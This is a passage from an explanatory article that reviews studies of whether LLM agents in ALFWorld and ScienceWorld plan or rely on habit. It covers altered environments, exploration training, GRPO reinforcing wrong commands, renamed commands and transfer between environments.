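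A thought can fit the situation and still have little effect on the command. To measure this effect, Liu, Wang and colleagues had agents choose commands with and without writing a thought first, at several points during training. Most of their detailed results come from training on successful GPT-5.4 transcripts, though they report similar trends with reinforcement learning. Agents chose better commands with thoughts throughout, but the advantage didn't grow because commands chosen without thoughts improved just as fast. This suggests that much of the improvement came from learning to respond directly to the prompt. That resembles a heuristic policy, although a model could also do some planning without writing it down.

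Liu, Wang and colleagues also replaced agents' thoughts with ones that supported a different command. The longer an agent had trained, the more often it kept the command it would have chosen from the prompt alone. This could be good judgment, since the inserted thought came from an unrelated situation and a competent agent should ignore it.

A change to the training method suggests that relying on the prompt also does some harm. For 30% of the training examples, the researchers updated the model only on the thought, not on the command that followed. With GRPO, this raised success on ALFWorld's held-back task types from 44% to 52% for Qwen3-4B and from 86% to 89% for Qwen3-8B, while results on the trained types barely changed. In tests after training on transcripts, resistance to swapped thoughts also stopped increasing.

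## Performance when objects, layouts or rules change

Most of the ALFWorld success rates so far come from the 134 unseen tasks, which have new rooms but the same task types, commands and rules as the training tasks. An agent needs very little planning to do well on them, and they are evidently close enough to the training tasks that copying works. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) report that a rule-based program completes 89.6% of the unseen tasks. Qwen2.5-7B completed 94.1% after they trained it to imitate successful scripted runs. Without that training, the same model completed 29.9% with a plain prompt and 83.6% when the prompt included recorded attempts at similar training tasks.

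Leaving whole task types out of training makes the test harder. Qwen3-4B's success rate fell by about half under this condition, and *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports a similar weakness. After ordinary reinforcement learning on four ALFWorld task types, an agent completed 58.1% of cooling tasks and 36.0% of two-object tasks, neither of which it had trained on. The two-object result is more informative because placing two objects requires no new commands. Training the agent to explore and adapt improved its performance by 23% on cooling tasks and about 14% on two-object tasks.

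But even a new task type does not change the rules of the household. To test whether an agent predicts the effects of its commands, researchers also have to change those effects.

### Three altered versions of ALFWorld

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues made three altered copies of 274 ALFWorld test tasks, each with one kind of change.

| Change | Example | What an agent needs |
|---|---|---|
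| Relocated objects | A mug is in a drawer instead of on the counter | A search that doesn't rely on remembered places |
| Changed preconditions | The agent has to clear a receptacle before putting anything in it | A new sequence of commands |
| Added distractors | Several extra books lie around when the task calls for a specific one | Attention to which object the goal names |

An agent trained only to complete tasks did substantially worse on the altered tasks. An agent also trained to explore had the highest success rate and the smallest decline, provided it could explore the room before receiving its task. The paper's text doesn't give the size of the drop for each kind of change.

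Changing an action's preconditions should best distinguish planning from routine, because the usual sequence of commands stops working and the agent has to work out what is missing. If objects are moved, an agent that has memorized where mugs are will fail, but one that routinely checks every receptacle will still find them. Adding distractors mainly tests whether the agent identifies the right object. Standard ALFWorld goals accept any object of the right type, so extra books would make those tasks easier unless the altered version requires one particular book.

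Some changed preconditions are more useful tests than others. Another of the paper's examples is a container that used to be open and now starts closed. ALFWorld is full of closed drawers and fridges, so any good routine already includes opening them. Having to clear a receptacle first is much less familiar.

The early exploration also complicates the comparison. An agent that has already looked around may know where the relocated mug is before its task begins, so it may succeed because of that information rather than better planning.

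### Measuring and training exploration

To measure exploration separately from success, Ye and colleagues put agents in an environment without a task and let them take up to 100 steps. A program lists everything there is to discover: places, objects, and actions that work, such as opening a particular drawer. If there are $M$ of these checkpoints, exploration checkpoint coverage is

$$\text{ECC}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[c_i \in \tau],$$

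the share of checkpoints $c_i$ that the agent reaches in its exploration $\tau$. The program checks this by matching text in the simulator's replies, so no language model has to judge the result.

Each agent then wrote a summary of what it had learned, and Qwen3-4B attempted tasks with that summary in its prompt. The last two columns show how many percentage points the summary added to Qwen3-4B's success rate.

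| Explorer | Coverage, ALFWorld | Coverage, ScienceWorld | Effect, ALFWorld | Effect, ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.5% | 29.3% | −2.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 32.8% | 12.9% | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.3% | 38.7% | +1.9 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.8% | 89.3% | +6.3 | +11.7 |

A thin summary hurt performance slightly, while a thorough one helped, especially in ScienceWorld. Training on tasks also reduced coverage, by more than half in ScienceWorld. The unusual instruction may have caused part of that drop. In one transcript, a task-trained agent ended its exploration with `done` after looking at the room once, perhaps because it had never trained without a goal.

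The researchers then rewarded coverage directly, mixing one exploration attempt into training for every five task attempts. Qwen3-4B's success rate on the ordinary ALFWorld tasks rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and to 92.7% when it explored first. In ScienceWorld, its success rate rose only from 54.9% to 55.2%, and to 56.9% when it explored first, so more exploration didn't solve the harder part of those tasks.

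Exploration training changed the agent's behavior in failed attempts more than it changed the averages. With task training alone, 63.4% of actions in failed attempts were repeats, and the agent never recovered from an error. With exploration training, the repeat rate was 24.9% and the recovery rate was 20.1%. When a rule changes, an agent's first command will usually fail, so its chance of success depends heavily on how it responds.

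### How training can reinforce a wrong command

Why would training leave an agent repeating a command that doesn't work? A common explanation is that a useless command in a successful attempt shares the reward. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, a study that also goes by the title *Gradient Coupling*, argue that this can't be the whole story, because the same command appears in failed attempts too. Suppose an agent issues a flawed command with probability $q$, and the command raises its risk of failure by $r$. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the expected advantage of the command under GRPO is

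$$A = qr(q-1),$$

which is negative unless $q$ is 0 or 1. On average, training should therefore discourage the command.

The researchers' explanation is that training on one situation also changes the agent's behavior in similar ones. Consecutive prompts in ALFWorld differ by little more than one observation, and the agent chooses from a small set of commands. When the researchers updated a model on a single prompt and command, the probabilities of commands in other prompts also shifted, and the same command's probability shifted most. An agent rewarded for going to cabinet 4 could therefore become more likely to go there again after finding it empty.

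The effect can be stronger than the correction. Suppose the flawed command adds a 20% risk of failure, and updates from similar situations increase the command's probability with a constant strength of 0.03.

| Probability of the flawed command | Correction | Push | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.018 | +0.03 | rises |
| 50% | −0.050 | +0.03 | falls |
| 90% | −0.018 | +0.03 | rises |

In this example, a command whose probability starts below about 82% settles near 18%, while one that starts higher keeps becoming more likely. Liu, Wu and colleagues call probabilities above 50% the danger zone, because beyond that point the correction weakens as the habit grows stronger. They therefore recommend preparing a model with demonstrations first, so that bad habits are rare when reinforcement learning begins.

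As a remedy, they trained the agent to judge whether actions were good or bad while it learned to act, aiming to make it represent similar-looking good and bad actions differently. They also put summaries of the agent's common mistakes in the prompt. The table gives success rates with GRPO first, then with the added judging.

| | Familiar tasks | New tasks, familiar types | New types |
|---|---|---|---|
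| ALFWorld, 1.5B model | 86.7% → 89.8% | 85.9% → 88.2% | 69.7% → 81.5% |
| ALFWorld, 7B model | 92.3% → 93.4% | 91.7% → 92.8% | 85.1% → 89.8% |
| ScienceWorld, 1.5B model | 59.4% → 62.7% | 50.0% → 54.6% | 37.5% → 46.1% |
| ScienceWorld, 7B model | 72.4% → 77.3% | 59.3% → 67.0% | 41.4% → 46.1% |

In ALFWorld, the agents' scores fell by less than one percentage point on new tasks of a familiar type, which is further evidence that such tasks are a weak test. The smaller model's score fell by another 16 points on new types of task, and the remedy recovered more than half of that loss.

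The results fit the explanation but don't establish it. Some training labels came from a much larger model, DeepSeek V3, so the agents also received information about good actions that ordinary GRPO doesn't provide. GiGPO had already brought the 7B model to 91.4% on ALFWorld's new types without any judging.

### The same commands under new names

A simpler change is to rename the commands. The synonym test by Verma and colleagues edited only the exemplars, whereas Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, renamed the simulator's own commands and described each one in the prompt. One version used synonyms, such as `navigate to` for `go to`, and the other used meaningless symbols. The tasks and the effects of the commands stayed the same.

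They tested models before and after training on recorded solutions that used the original names. These are the scores for two of the four models:

| Agent | ALFWorld: original | Synonyms | Symbols | ScienceWorld: original | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
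| Gemma3-12B, untrained | 22.5 | 25.0 | 27.0 | 38.7 | 35.8 | 29.7 |
| Gemma3-12B, trained | 46.0 | 31.5 | 13.0 | 84.7 | 57.1 | 50.6 |

The untrained models performed well with new names in ALFWorld, so renaming didn't make the tasks much harder. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score by 5 points with the original names but lowered it by 10 to 15 points with the new ones. In ScienceWorld, the trained models kept part of their advantage, which suggests that they learned something about the tasks as well as the wording.

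In one ALFWorld transcript, a trained agent kept typing `go to` after the simulator had repeatedly rejected it, even though the correct command was in its prompt. A planner could make this mistake once, but an agent that keeps making it is following a habit, at least in how it writes commands. The agent may still have chosen the right destination.

Ordinary training doesn't discourage this habit. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) point out in *One Task, Many Interfaces* that an agent that reads descriptions earns the same reward as one that recognizes familiar names, as long as the names stay the same. They trained agents to choose equivalent tools with similar probability under different names and arrangements. In function calling, where a model selects software tools, unfamiliar changes to the interface cut a trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25%, and their method recovered 10.5%. They didn't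 test the method on household tasks.

### From ALFWorld to ScienceWorld

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that reinforcement learning on ALFWorld raised Llama 3.1 8B's success there by 60.6 percentage points but lowered its ScienceWorld success from 18.0% to 10.0%. If the training had taught the model to plan in general, its ScienceWorld performance should also have improved. Training on ScienceWorld lowered its ALFWorld success only slightly, from 21.9% to 19.8%.

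After training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the agent had a success rate of 13.0% on ScienceWorld, higher than after training on ALFWorld, even though ALFWorld is more similar to ScienceWorld. Liu, Guan and colleagues suggest that training in environments with more information to process and longer tasks better preserves general ability. Adding irrelevant text to ALFWorld's observations during training raised the ScienceWorld success rate to 12.5%. They also found that writing out reasoning during training helped agents keep their abilities in other environments.

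ALFWorld training may still have taught Llama some planning, despite the drop. Llama could do almost nothing in ScienceWorld until the researchers trained it on expert demonstrations, and later training may have erased some of what it had just learned about ScienceWorld's commands. If it forgot how to connect a wire, for example, it would fail tasks that require wiring however well it planned.

Training an agent in one environment can slightly improve its performance in others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld and tested it in four other environments, which covered web shopping, question answering, crafting and a grid world. Its success rate rose by 65.4 points in ALFWorld but by an average of only 3.1 points in the others.

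### A microwave that has to be empty

Changing a single rule can separate abilities that these averages combine. Suppose a microwave now heats an object only if nothing else is inside. The agent is at a countertop with an apple on it, and the closed microwave contains a mug. The agent can still hold only one object at a time. These runs are made-up examples with shortened commands, and they end when the apple is hot.

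| Step | Routine | Planner that knows the rule | Planner that has to find the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `take apple` | `go to microwave` | `take apple` |
| 2 | `go to microwave` | `open microwave`: a mug | `go to microwave` |
| 3 | `heat apple`: nothing happens | `take mug` | `heat apple`: nothing happens |
| 4 | `heat apple`: nothing happens | `go to countertop` | `open microwave`: a mug |
| 5 | `heat apple`: nothing happens | `put mug` | `heat apple`: nothing happens |
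| 6 | repeats until the steps run out | `take apple` | `go to countertop` |
| 7 | | `go to microwave` | `put apple` |
| 8 | | `heat apple`: **hot** | `go to microwave` |
| 9 | | | `take mug` |
| 10 | | | `go to countertop` |
| 11 | | | `put mug` |
| 12 | | | `take apple` |
| 13 | | | `go to microwave` |
| 14 | | | `heat apple`: **hot** |

The planner that accounts for the rule leaves the apple where it is, because the agent would need a free hand to remove anything from the microwave. This choice is good evidence of prediction because the agent makes it before any command has failed.

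The planner that has to find the rule starts with the same steps as the routine. At step 3 it gets the response "Nothing happens", which could mean that the door must be open, the microwave is broken or the command is misspelled. It opens the door and sees the mug, but heating fails again, so the closed door wasn't the only problem. It then has to guess that the mug matters. If it suspects a broken microwave instead, it may search for another one until it runs out of steps, even though it could have planned well if it had known the rule.

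A tester should run the task both with and without telling the agent the rule. An agent that succeeds only when told has trouble finding the rule, while one that fails both times has trouble using it. The prompt should state the rule as a fact ("the microwave heats only one object at a time"), because an instruction to empty the microwave would supply part of the plan. It also shouldn't list the admissible actions, because the list would reveal the problem.

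Agents can be slow to discover even ALFWorld's normal rules. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that took fourteen exploratory steps to learn that it can clean an object at a sink without turning on the faucet. Their system saves such lessons for later tasks and rejects any that apply to only one situation. A lesson about how sinks work remains useful when objects move, but causes errors if the sink's rule changes.

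*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can revise the rules it has learned. The agent stores each rule as a testable claim that if condition $C$ holds and it takes action $A$, result $Y$ will follow. A surprising result can prompt a new claim but doesn't count as evidence for it. The claim can guide plans only after it has passed further tests, and later counterexamples can narrow it or remove it from use.

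With GPT-5.4, this agent completed 76.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 44.8% for a version that couldn't use learned rules. ALFWorld's rules stayed fixed in that test, so the gain shows the value of learning rules rather than of revising them. The researchers tested revision in MiniGrid, a grid world whose rules they changed without announcing it. The agent dropped its outdated rules and recovered.

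A drawback of this caution is that, in the microwave example, a single success wouldn't be enough for the agent to start planning to empty the microwave first. It would need supporting evidence from later attempts before relying on the new rule.
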